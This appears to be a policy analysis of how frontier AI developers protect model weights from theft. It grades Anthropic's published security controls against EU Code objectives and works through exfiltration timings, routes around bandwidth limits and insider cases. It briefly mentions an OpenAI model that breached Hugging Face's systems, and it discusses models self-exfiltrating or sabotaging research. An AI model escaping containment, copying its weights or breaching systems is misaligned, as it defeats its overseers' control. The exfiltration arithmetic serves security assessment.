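Anthropic's earlier policies worked through what Anthropic calls "if-then" commitments: if a model passed a certain capability level, then stricter safeguards had to follow, including against weight theft. In place of the general commitment to pause that GovAI describes, version 3.0 has duties that depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold, except for the last one:

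- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case for safety. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary.
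- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The most likely situation falls between the first two. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. If so, Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that nobody else was close. The second duty requires evidence about every relevant competitor, so one careless or secretive company is enough to keep it from applying. Even a well-protected competitor might not provide that evidence, because developers withhold security details to avoid helping attackers.

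Anthropic attributes this change to a collective action problem. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Google similarly argues that security levels are effective only if the whole field adopts them, and "of limited social utility if not". It had already described its levels as minimums for the field in an earlier version of its framework, introduced in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

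Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is about 27 per cent. If one company reduces its own risk to 1 per cent, the total falls to about 20 per cent. If all three do so, it falls to 3 per cent. In this invented example, one company acting alone achieves much less than all three together, but it still removes about a quarter of the overall risk.

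That calculation assumes that the thefts are independent. A patient thief who wants any powerful model will move on to the easiest target, and the careful company's efforts then achieve little for society. But a thief who wants one particular model, or an employee who has access to only one, cannot switch so easily. When a company leads the field in some dangerous capability, thieves also have no equally good model to steal instead, so its security matters most while it is ahead. Anthropic's first duty reflects this, although Anthropic itself judges whether it has a "significant lead".

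The argument is also weaker for security than for other safeguards, because theft harms the owner too. Stolen weights can save a competitor the cost of training, so a company has a commercial reason to protect its weights even if no other company does. That reason probably justifies good protection against criminals and rivals, but it may not justify SL4, which RAND expects to reduce productivity considerably. The collective action problem is most serious for the expensive levels meant to stop states, which both companies only recommend.

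In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's list of complaints against Anthropic. Calvin writes that version 3 of the company's policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. He also calls the Frontier Compliance Framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal deployments. Internal deployments matter for weight security because someone could steal the weights of a model in internal use. Amodei answered with a list of steps Anthropic had taken to its own disadvantage, including delaying the release of its Mythos model.

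*Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, calls Anthropic's earlier offer to slow down if every rival did "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival will always refuse. This is a fair criticism of any duty that requires all competitors to act first. It applies less to Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which does not depend on competitors. Anthropic also writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but this does not commit it to pausing, and no outsider could show that it had failed to consider doing so.

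### Whether goals rose with capability in 2026

Under the Code, a Security Goal should rise as models become more capable. Google raised its stated goal for misuse risks in April 2026, replacing SL2 with SL2+ and adding insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to its scope. This was an improvement, since RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders. The change brought Google's goal closer to, but not above, the minimum that the Code had set nine months earlier.

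OpenAI's case is a better test because a specific model forced the change. On 7 August 2026, the company disclosed that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the evidence came from evaluations over "the past few days", and the company reached its conclusion the night before. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as a preliminary assessment, accompanied by enhanced security controls, and reports that OpenAI took the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology.

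On 18 August, OpenAI announced work on "monitoring, alignment, and containment safeguards across all stages of the training process" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios reported that the company had paused deployment-focused training for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September, 25 days after its first warning, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

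The requirement therefore had practical consequences during development. OpenAI also acted on a suspicion before it had proof, which is right when a danger is hard to measure. But the weights already existed when the company reached its first conclusion, so it was strengthening their protection after they had become worth stealing. Measure 6.1 is meant to avoid this delay by having signatories plan for expected capabilities. An assessor with access to OpenAI's Model Report could check whether the company had accounted for a model like Astra in its Security Goal before August.

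OpenAI was less clearly responding to the threat of theft. It said it introduced its new safeguards because of Astra's possible capabilities and because another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Monitoring, alignment and containment mainly keep a model from doing harm or escaping. They can also make theft harder, because it is usually more difficult for an intruder to copy files from a network that a model cannot escape. But having these safeguards is not the same as aiming to stop a foreign intelligence service, even though OpenAI's published finding about Astra makes it hard to exclude states from the attackers it expects.

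Version 3.1 of Google's framework has only one critical level for cyberattacks, for which it recommends SL2+ security. It would therefore recommend no more than SL2+ on cyber grounds for a Google model with Astra's abilities, however far the model exceeded the threshold. Google could choose stronger security, and the model might also reach one of the research thresholds. But the security recommended on cyber grounds stops rising at a point where OpenAI's requirements become stricter.

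Anthropic did not raise its written goal during 2026. Version 3.0 and its four updates kept ASL-3 as the promised standard and left SL4 as a recommendation. The company's practice seems to have gone beyond its policy in the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, its chief executive described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken. Mathur reports that the company had raised the security standard it requires before training its next models. It had also moved the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, partly to improve protection for its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

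A delay in training protects weights more directly than a delay in release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Pausing release keeps customers from misusing the models, but the weights are already on the company's servers, where a thief could take them. The six-week delay in training gave Anthropic time to prepare its defences before there were new weights to steal.

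The six-week delay also counts against the view that Anthropic would never slow down unless its rivals did. It is small compared with a full pause, but nothing in Anthropic's policy appears to have required it. The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training starts, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. The newsletter also reports the best evidence that the delay was real, which comes from a prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. In that prospectus, filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic had already told investors that it had delayed pre-training for more than a month to harden its weights against theft.

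Mathur describes the higher standard as making theft harder for hackers, but doesn't give a RAND level or a type of attacker. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, adds that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy, but doesn't identify the part. If it was the automated-research threshold, Anthropic's own advice would call for security against state-backed groups. The company's next Risk Report may clarify this. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, most recently in August 2026, and its policy requires each to discuss whether its models have crossed the thresholds and how its safeguards have changed.

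## What developers say about protecting stored and running weights

Appendices 4.1 to 4.3 of the Code contain 14 objectives on a company's network, its copies of the weights and the software that can access those copies. Anthropic has published enough detail to grade most of these objectives individually. Its May 2025 report on activating ASL-3 describes the controls it had added by then, and its *Risk Report: February 2026* lists ten notable controls for weight security. A blog post on the second Risk Report, published that August, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the same ten controls and adds that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which.

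Google's and OpenAI's safety frameworks give an assessor less detail. Google's April 2026 phrase "state-of-the-art security mitigations" is vague on every objective here, and OpenAI's framework gives only examples of controls. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sell cloud services, so their technical documentation for customers is more likely to describe encryption and data-centre controls. But a promise about customers' data does not necessarily cover the company's own model weights. The grades below cover only Anthropic, so they cannot show whether its rivals disclose more or less.

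| No. | Objective, in brief | Nearest statement | Date | Grade | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(1) | Prevent unauthorised network access | Only approved devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights | February 2026 | Partly met | Whether this includes partners' machines |
| 4.1(2) | Reduce social engineering | Hardware login keys that do not work on fake websites | February 2026 | Partly met | Which systems require them; other kinds of deception |
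| 4.1(3) | Reduce malware and misuse of portable devices | Only pre-approved software runs on employee devices | February 2026 | Partly met | Copying data onto a portable device |
| 4.1(4) | Reduce exploitation of flaws and malicious code | Same control | February 2026 | Partly met | Servers; how quickly Anthropic installs updates |
| 4.2(1) | Account for every copy | "Strict protocols" for copies, in an older standard | May 2025 | Vague | Any means of counting or locating copies |
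| 4.2(2) | Prevent copying to unmanaged devices | Technical controls stop anyone writing weights to storage outside the "security perimeter" | February 2026 | Partly met | Where the perimeter runs |
| 4.2(3) | Protect weights in transit and storage | "Encryption", in a list of network measures | May 2025 | Vague | Whether it covers weights; where the keys are |
| 4.2(4) | Protect weights in temporary storage | None | – | Silent | The whole objective |
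| 4.2(5) | Protect weights in use | A design for confidential computing | 2025 | Vague | Whether Anthropic uses it |
| 4.2(6) | Prevent physical access | Office security and an expectation of "physical security" for sensitive assets | May 2025 | Vague | Data centres |
| 4.3(2) | Reduce flaws and leaks in interfaces | Extra review of some code changes | May 2025 | Partly met | Which changes; existing interfaces |
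| 4.3(3) | Reduce theft through interfaces | Limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments | February 2026 | Partly met | The limits and the environments |

The table leaves out objectives 4.3(1) and 4.3(4), which concern who may reach the weights and belong with insider threats.

The wording does not show that any of the 12 objectives is met, so the number met could be anywhere from 0 to 12. It comes closest on 4.1(1) and 4.2(2). An assessor who relied on February's wording alone, and assumed that both statements cover every machine holding weights, could raise the minimum to 2.

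August's redactions make that hard to justify, because any of the hidden caveats could release Anthropic from a commitment. Four of the ten controls have no redacted caveat. If nothing suggests which four, a statement that relies on one control has a 40 per cent chance of being unqualified, and one that relies on two has a chance of about 13 per cent (4/10 × 3/9). Anthropic's security did not necessarily get worse between February and August, because the same caveats may have applied in February without being mentioned. In that case, Anthropic was more candid in its August report.

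### Network access, malware and updates

The controls in the February list work best in combination. Suppose a thief sends an Anthropic engineer a link to a fake login page. The engineer's hardware key won't work there because it is tied to the real site's address. The thief might instead steal a session token, the data that keeps a user logged in. But Anthropic rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, so the token should be useless on the thief's computer. Users of privileged cloud accounts also have to log in again every hour. The thief would therefore have to work from inside an approved location, probably through the engineer's laptop, which runs only pre-approved software.

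These statements are unusually easy to disprove. For example, a single successful login from an unapproved device to a system containing weights would disprove the statement about devices. Companies more often describe such measures the way Anthropic does in the earlier report, which lists single sign-on, session timeouts and role-based access without stating which systems use them.

The weak point is software that Anthropic has already approved. An allowlist (a list of permitted programs) lets an outdated browser run as readily as an updated one, and a thief who exploits a flaw in that browser may not need to install anything. Anthropic claimed in 2025 only that its allowlist and detection software block "less sophisticated malware". Installing updates promptly is the usual remedy and one of the most routine measures in the Code, but it is not among the ten controls. The closest current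 text is in Anthropic's July 2026 policy, which recommends that developers adopt "centralized controls on third-party applications and software updates". Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation itself but does not guarantee it, and gives no deadline for installing an update.

Anthropic says its allowlist can block malware however it arrives, which would include malware on a USB stick. But the objective for portable devices also covers malicious use of the stick, and the allowlist would not stop an employee from using an approved program to copy files onto it.

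### Copies of the weights

Anthropic made its strongest statement about copies of its weights in February 2026, when it described technical controls that prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter, "using cloud-native policy enforcement". In general, under a policy of this kind, the cloud platform blocks any attempt to save a file to a storage account outside a permitted group, even if the user has permission to read the file. The policy therefore restrains both a careless engineer and an intruder who has taken over that engineer's account.

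Such a rule does not control a laptop's USB port or a disk that someone removes from a server. Anthropic's restriction to managed devices partly closes this gap, because an unmanaged computer cannot log in and fetch the weights directly. The May 2025 report includes a weaker version of the same idea. It mentions "restricted storage locations" but does not specify what the restriction is or what it applies to.

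A developer can restrict where copies of its weights are stored without knowing where all the copies are. A forgotten copy on a test server inside the perimeter would comply with the storage rule, and nobody might think to delete it or check who can read it. Objective 4.2(1) is meant to prevent this. The closest statement from a developer is in the ASL-2 standard from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, reprinted in Anthropic's 2025 report. It calls for "strict protocols" to "regulate weight copies on company networks" but does not describe them.

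Anthropic publishes an inventory of its models. February's list has 19 entries, from Claude 1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a separate table covers government versions, customised models and models for internal research. A register that met objective 4.2(1) would also have to record which machines and backups hold each model. Anthropic does not state whether it has such a register.

### Encryption and physical access

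In May 2025, Anthropic listed "encryption" among its network security measures, next to segmentation and hardening, without mentioning weights. The statement would be true even if the company encrypted only its office traffic, so it fails the test that an assessor should be able to find it false. The older ASL-2 standard includes disk encryption in a "technology baseline", also without mentioning weights. Anthropic's other controls make it very unlikely that its weights are unencrypted, but the grade depends on what the company has stated.

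Neither statement covers the storage of encryption keys. The hardware keys that Anthropic mentions many times are login devices that employees carry, and they are not necessarily connected to the keys that decrypt the weights.

Neither the 2025 report nor the list of ten controls contains anything relevant to objective 4.2(4), which covers decrypted copies in temporary storage. Another grader might count Anthropic's 2025 design for confidential computing towards this objective, which would change the grade from "silent" to "vague" but would not change the floor or the ceiling.

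On physical access, Anthropic described "layered office security, monitoring, and guest management" and the secure destruction of storage media. Its list of possible attacks also includes intruders breaking into offices to steal devices or plant surveillance equipment. Objective 4.2(6), however, concerns the data centres that house the weights. The ASL-3 standard says that protection of sensitive assets should include physical security, which is enough for a grade of "vague". It would not help anyone check who can enter a server room or how often guards inspect it.

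### Software that can reach the weights

Many programs need access to the weights, including those that train the model, serve customers and run tests. A mistake in any of them could leak data. In 2025, Anthropic described three protections for this code: extra reviews of some changes, designated teams responsible for critical parts, and mandatory cryptographic signatures, which show who made each change and reveal later tampering. An auditor could check the signature requirement by looking for unsigned changes.

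Because of the word "some", the statement does not cover the whole objective. It also covers only changes, whereas the Code's listed measure is a review of every interface with access to the weights, including those nobody has changed for years. Anthropic also uses its model Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Under the Code, automated review is enough on its own only if it matches the highest standard the company applies to other sensitive code. A process designed to save time on less sensitive files may not qualify.

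Appendix 3.4 of the Code calls for signatories to give evaluators, where appropriate, access to a model's activations and gradients, the internal numbers it produces while it runs or learns. These can amount to far more data than a written answer, so an interface built to export them makes it easier to hide a theft of the weights. Under the same provision, signatories should consider this risk and secure the evaluations accordingly.

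### How a limit on outbound bandwidth slows a theft

For objective 4.3(3), the Code suggests limiting the output of each interface. Anthropic describes a broader control that the Code does not name. It limits all data leaving the environment that holds the weights, including data sent by programs the company does not know about, such as an intruder's copying tool.

A limit of this kind works roughly as follows:

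1. The company places the machines that hold the weights in a separate network environment with few exits.
2. Equipment at each exit measures the outgoing data and enforces a maximum rate.
3. The company learns how much data normally leaves and why.
4. An intruder who reaches the weights has to send them out slowly, either to stay under the maximum or to avoid standing out.
5. Monitoring software flags the unusual traffic, and the security team blocks it before the copy is complete.

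In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic called the limits in the third step "a forcing function" that made it understand its data flows, which also helped it detect and respond to attacks.

If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes (1.6 × 10^13 bits) and an intruder covertly sends them out at 10 megabits per second, the copy takes 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days. At 1 megabit per second it takes about 185 days. These figures are invented, but Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte". The last column shows the case where the thief first reduces each weight from 16 bits to four, which RAND warns could happen.

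| Covert rate | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Four-bit copy (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

At the slowest rate, a full copy takes six months. Epoch AI estimated that open models lag behind the frontier by about four months on average, so a comparable model might be free to download by the time the theft finished. A low enough rate limit can therefore make theft pointless for someone who wants the newest capabilities, even if nobody notices the attempt.

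The lowest workable limit depends on the company's legitimate traffic. Suppose the servers send customers a million tokens (fragments of words) per second at four bytes each, or 32 megabits per second. An extra 10 megabits per second would raise the total by about 31 per cent, which monitoring should catch. An extra 1 megabit per second would raise it by 3 per cent and could be mistaken for a normal rise in demand. If the company set the limit at 50 megabits per second to allow for growth, an intruder could use the spare 18 without slowing any customer's service and finish the theft in a little over ten days. The company therefore needs both the limit, to rule out fast thefts, and monitoring that can find slow ones within weeks or months.

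An incident from April 2026 gives some idea of how long an intrusion can last. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which remained reachable for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors could use the models but never reached any weights, and the systems that hold weights are probably monitored more closely. But if an intruder in those systems went unnoticed for two weeks, they could copy about three quarters of the 2-terabyte file at 10 megabits per second, or less than 8 per cent at 1 megabit per second.

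A bandwidth limit leaves several other routes open:

- Someone can carry the weights out of the building on a disk.
- The developer itself has to send weights to new data centres, and at 10 megabits per second each delivery would take 18.5 days. It therefore needs a faster, exempt route, which an intruder would try to use.
- If ten sites hold the same weights and each has its own limit of 10 megabits per second, a thief with access to all ten can take a tenth of the file from each and finish in less than two days.
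- An intruder can run the model where it is. The Code defines exfiltration as "access or transfer", and the limit slows only transfer.
- A competitor can train its own model on the outputs, a method called distillation. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic treats about 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful attack of this kind, if they also make the other model measurably better. At an assumed 20 kilobytes each, they would pass through a 10-megabit connection in under three minutes.

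It is unclear how much protection Anthropic's own limits provide. In May 2025, Anthropic called them "preliminary" and hoped to lower them over time, until even an intruder deep in its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights undetected. By February 2026, it no longer called them preliminary and wrote that they make a large theft "more time-consuming and detectable", which would be true of almost any limit. If Anthropic published an upper bound, such as the minimum number of days a full copy would take, outsiders could judge the control without attackers learning much about how it works.

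### Where the detail is missing

Anthropic's commitments partly meet all four objectives on general company security and both graded objectives on interfaces, but only one of the six objectives on the weights themselves. The matches are mostly in ordinary company security, and the gaps are mostly in the inventory of copies, the storage of keys and the inspection of data centres.

Anthropic explains its bandwidth limits at length, although they are its least conventional control, and hardly mentions encryption or software updates, which are among its most conventional. The difference in detail is therefore not simply a result of companies describing routine controls and hiding advanced ones. In the 2025 report, Anthropic concentrated on recently added controls and summarised the rest because security professionals would already know them. It referred readers to its trust website for the older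 ASL-2 controls, so an assessor should search that site before concluding that the company is silent on encryption or updates.

Secrecy could reasonably explain the missing detail on keys, since naming the system that stores them would show attackers what to target. Data centres are mostly the responsibility of the companies that run them. Neither reason applies to a register of copies. Anthropic could state that it has one, that it covers every site and how often staff check it, while telling attackers almost nothing useful, so an official should ask about this gap before the others.

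The published list may also change, because Anthropic has promised to maintain its level of protection but not each specific control. If one of the ten controls is missing from the next Risk Report, the assessor should look for a replacement before lowering a grade, and ask for one if none is listed.

### Weights on partners' machines

Many of the machines that hold Anthropic's weights belong to other companies. In February 2026, Anthropic served its main commercial models directly and through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. It also had versions for national security work on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. These three companies also develop models that compete with Anthropic's.

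Some of the ten controls may not apply to servers run by Anthropic's partners. Anthropic writes that only devices it manages can log in to systems containing weights. If "systems" includes a partner's servers, the partner's administrators could not log in from their own computers, which seems unlikely. The statement probably covers only the environments that Anthropic runs. The scope of its storage rule is also unclear, because Anthropic does not specify whether a partner's data centre is inside the "security perimeter".

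In a separate 2025 statement, Anthropic said that third-party partners "must implement equivalent security controls", including multi-factor login, code review by several people, separation from other customers' systems, protections against insiders, audit logs and approval before anyone gains access to a deployed model. The statement sets out what partners must do but does not report what Anthropic has found them doing. The list omits encryption, a record of copies and control over who enters the building, although the word "including" suggests it may not be complete. The statement also does not name the partners or explain what happens if one fails to meet the requirements.

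The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which the post takes to include teams at the companies that host its weights. The post argues that Anthropic was unlikely to withstand those teams and so was probably breaking its own policy. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied briefly that the policy update of 14 May 2025 had dealt with the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders from the commitment. The author took this to mean that Anthropic counts its compute providers' employees as insiders and their executives as sophisticated insiders.

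The policy's wording does not fit well with counting partners' staff as insiders. Anthropic attaches its definition of insiders to the phrase "internal employees", and its older ASL-2 standard covers suppliers and its own workforce under separate headings. If partners' staff are not insiders, a spying team at a cloud company is an outside attacker, and the promise still covers attacks by that team. If they are insiders, the promise would not cover attacks by a junior administrator with access to the right servers, but it would cover attacks by an executive without that access, because the definition of a sophisticated insider depends on access, not rank.

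If Anthropic's commitment doesn't cover partners' staff, nobody has publicly promised to stop the people best placed to copy the weights from those servers. If it does cover them, Anthropic has promised something that is technically very hard to do without confidential computing, which it was still designing in 2025.

A provider's promises, such as AWS's binding promise to keep its operators out of customers' machines, can fill part of the gap. The protection is clearest when Anthropic rents machines as a customer. Amazon runs the Bedrock service, so it may be both the operator and the customer for the machines behind it, and the promise would then offer less protection. An assessor should ask which arrangement applies to the weights and who holds the decryption keys.

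Under the Code, a developer remains responsible for protecting its model's weights when a partner holds them. Objective 4.2(1) covers copies "across all devices and locations", with no exception for rented ones. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also signed the Code, but they committed only to protecting their own models. If thieves took Claude's weights from a partner's data centre, the AI Office would turn first to Anthropic, which would need to show what it had required of the partner and how it had checked.

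According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report lists new computing capacity, spread across providers with uneven security, as one reason protecting weights will get harder. Some providers may well have better physical security than Anthropic could, such as a cloud built for secret government work. But because a thief needs only one copy, a statement about the best-protected site would not show that the weights are secure.

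## Insider threats, including the model itself

Encryption and network controls mainly stop people who don't have permission to access the weights, but insiders already have that permission or work beside someone who does. Seven of the Code's 25 objectives deal mainly with insiders: the four in Appendix 4.4, two on who can access the weights (4.3(1) and 4.3(4)), and one on testing the protections (4.5(4)).

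### How the controls on people work

A background check confirms an applicant's identity and looks for warning signs such as a false work history or a criminal record. Objective 4.4(1) covers contractors as well as employees, and anyone who "might reasonably obtain" access to unreleased weights, so a company cannot limit the checks to the small team that handles the files. Outside evaluators probably need checks too, because Samwald and colleagues make evaluators' access to models subject to this objective. A check cannot predict whether someone will fall into debt or accept a rival's offer three years later, and the Code does not call for repeat checks.

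Training under objective 4.4(2) relies on colleagues, who may notice odd behaviour before any software does, such as someone asking for files unrelated to their job or lending out their badge. Training works only if staff know where to report this behaviour and don't expect to suffer for reporting it. It does little against a thief who works alone and behaves normally.

Objective 4.3(1) limits access to the people and programs that need it. Objective 4.3(4) limits how many people can open or copy the weight files directly, rather than through a tool that restricts what they get back. Both leave fewer potential thieves and fewer accounts worth hijacking, but they do not restrain the people who still have access. Two-person approval, which the Code does not list, restrains them because a thief then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. Access logs help to identify the thief and may stop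 a slow theft if someone reads them in time.

For objective 4.5(4), the Code lists one measure, periodic "personnel integrity testing", which it does not define. In a typical test, a tester might pose as a recruiter, offer an engineer money for an internal file, and record whether the engineer refuses and reports the offer. Such tests are more useful for measuring how staff respond than for catching thieves. If two of 1,000 employees would sell the weights and the company tests 100 people a year at random, it has about a 19 per cent chance of testing at least one of the two, who may recognise the test anyway. But if only 40 of the 100 report the offer, the company learns that its training isn't working. Staff may also resent the tests, which could make them less willing to report real approaches, and the company depends on those reports.

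Objective 4.4(4) concerns sabotage. Someone who can alter training data might teach a model to misbehave in particular circumstances. A company can record a cryptographic fingerprint of each dataset when it approves the data, then check the fingerprint before training. This reveals changes made after approval but not before it. It also doesn't cover the training code or the scoring system that rewards a model's answers, and an insider could do as much damage by altering those.

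### What an insider took from Google

The criminal case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how an insider can get past such controls, although he stole technical documents rather than model weights. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he joined Google in 2019, and the original indictment dated his uploads to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

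The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that the engineer, Ding, stole more than 2,000 pages describing Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training and running models. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions but upheld the others, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that he was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000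 in restitution. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

A background check in 2019 could not have found Ding's outside interests, because he began discussing a senior job with a Chinese company around June 2022 and was founding his own by early 2023. A later check might have found them, but Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors said he hid both roles from Google. Prosecutors also said he had an intern use his badge several times while he was in China, to make it look as if he was in the office. An intern trained to recognise insider threats might have refused and told someone.

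Ding kept uploading files to a personal account for almost a year, despite whatever monitoring Google had. His lawyers argued that many employees and contractors could open most of the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury convicted him anyway, but wide access is a security problem even when it is no legal defence, because one more person opening a file is unlikely to look suspicious when thousands are allowed to.

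The size of model weights would have slowed such a theft, but would not have prevented it on its own. Even with outgoing data capped at 10 megabits per second, a thief who went unnoticed for 346 days could copy a 2-terabyte model 18 times over.

The courts may not deter such thieves much either. NDTV Profit reports that the standard sentencing range for Ding was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low.

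### From "insider threat safeguards" to named controls

Developers promised to guard against insider threats well before the Code. In July 2023, seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, voluntarily pledged to the White House to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for unreleased weights. The full text also called for limiting access to people whose jobs required it and for a programme to detect insider threats. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies, this time including xAI, repeated the phrase about safeguards without those details, and neither pledge described a control already in place.

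In its May 2025 report, Anthropic describes two-party control over access to its model weights. Any employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The company had discussed this control in a July 2023 post and included it in a non-binding plan in October 2024.

These are the grades for Anthropic's statements on the seven objectives:

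| No. | Objective, in brief | Nearest statement | Date | Grade | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3(1) | Prevent unnecessary access to weights | Two-party control with expiring permission | May 2025 | Partly met | Which programs have access; any exceptions |
| 4.3(4) | Reduce risk from insiders and hijacked accounts | Same control | May 2025 | Partly met | How many people can request or approve access |
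| 4.4(1) | Stop insiders who seek work in order to reach weights | None | – | Silent | The whole objective |
| 4.4(2) | Make staff aware of insider threats | Plan to educate employees and encourage reporting | October 2024 | Vague | Whether the training takes place |
| 4.4(3) | Reduce self-exfiltration | Limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments | February 2026 | Partly met | Isolation of the model itself |
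| 4.4(4) | Reduce sabotage of training and use | Signed code changes and checks on outside software | May 2025 | Partly met | Training data |
| 4.5(4) | Validate protections against insiders | Plan for staged attacks that include insider scenarios | October 2024 | Vague | Whether the tests took place |

None of the seven is met in words, and none is excluded, so the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 7.

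Permissions that expire could be a good substitute for the six-monthly access check under the Code's objective 4.3(1), because they leave fewer old permissions to review. But Anthropic's report also lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as unfinished work. An assessor should ask whether any of those exceptions applied to two-party control.

Anthropic probably runs background checks even though its security commitments don't mention them. The company is certified under ISO 27001, a security standard whose controls include screening job candidates. But a company can leave out individual controls if it justifies doing so, and the public can't learn from a certificate who was checked or how thoroughly.

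Anthropic's older ASL-2 standard requires regular security training for all employees, on topics such as strong passwords. This is different from teaching them to recognise a dishonest colleague. Anthropic (2026) also expanded its channels for staff to report breaches of its scaling policy. Those channels concern the company's own compliance, although employees who trust them may be more willing to report other problems.

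Some statements mention insider threats only in general terms. Anthropic, for example, requires its partners to have "insider threat protections" without specifying any. Google DeepMind names background checks and reviews of training data, but only as measures that its SL2+ security level "may include", so it does not clearly commit to either.

The Future of Life Institute's comparison of safety frameworks lists no controls on staff for OpenAI, Meta or xAI, though their frameworks may contain some.

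### The insiders Anthropic left out

Two-party control applies to people who can request access to the weights. These are also the people Anthropic excluded from its ASL-3 security standard.

Version 2.2 of the company's policy covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights. It excludes insiders compromised by a state and "sophisticated" insiders, who have lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access. The labels are misleading because they depend on access, not skill. Even a new engineer counts as sophisticated if they can log in to a server that processes weights.

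Before 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic calls the change "a minor revision". Eight days after making it, the company announced that it had activated its ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic explains the exclusion in the policy's changelog. For chemical and biological weapons, it was concerned about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft. It also judged that the relatively few employees who could steal the weights did not significantly affect the risk. For models that could automate AI research, its main concern was sabotage by the models themselves, which generally does not require theft.

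The argument about weapons is incomplete because one employee could publish the weights, giving everyone access. The risk therefore depends on how many employees have access. Suppose each of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year. The chance of a leak that year is then about 1 per cent with 100 such employees and about 22 per cent with 2,500.

In *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critic estimated that Anthropic's reading of "sophisticated insider", which includes staff at its cloud partners, covered 2,000 to 3,000 people. He and the readers he consulted had assumed the term covered 50 to 100. An Anthropic employee replied that most insiders worked at Anthropic itself and doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access. The employee did not give a total, and outsiders do not know which figure is closer.

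The same employee had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorised to access the weights. The policy referred instead to access to systems that process the weights, which potentially covers a much larger group. The employee asked around but was still not sure why, and promised to argue for clearer wording in the next version.

Other critics objected to the timing, because an announcement that a company has met a standard means less if the company lowered that standard days earlier. In Anthropic's defence, it published the change with its reasons and still applied two-party control to the people it had excluded, though it no longer promised that its controls would be strong enough to stop them.

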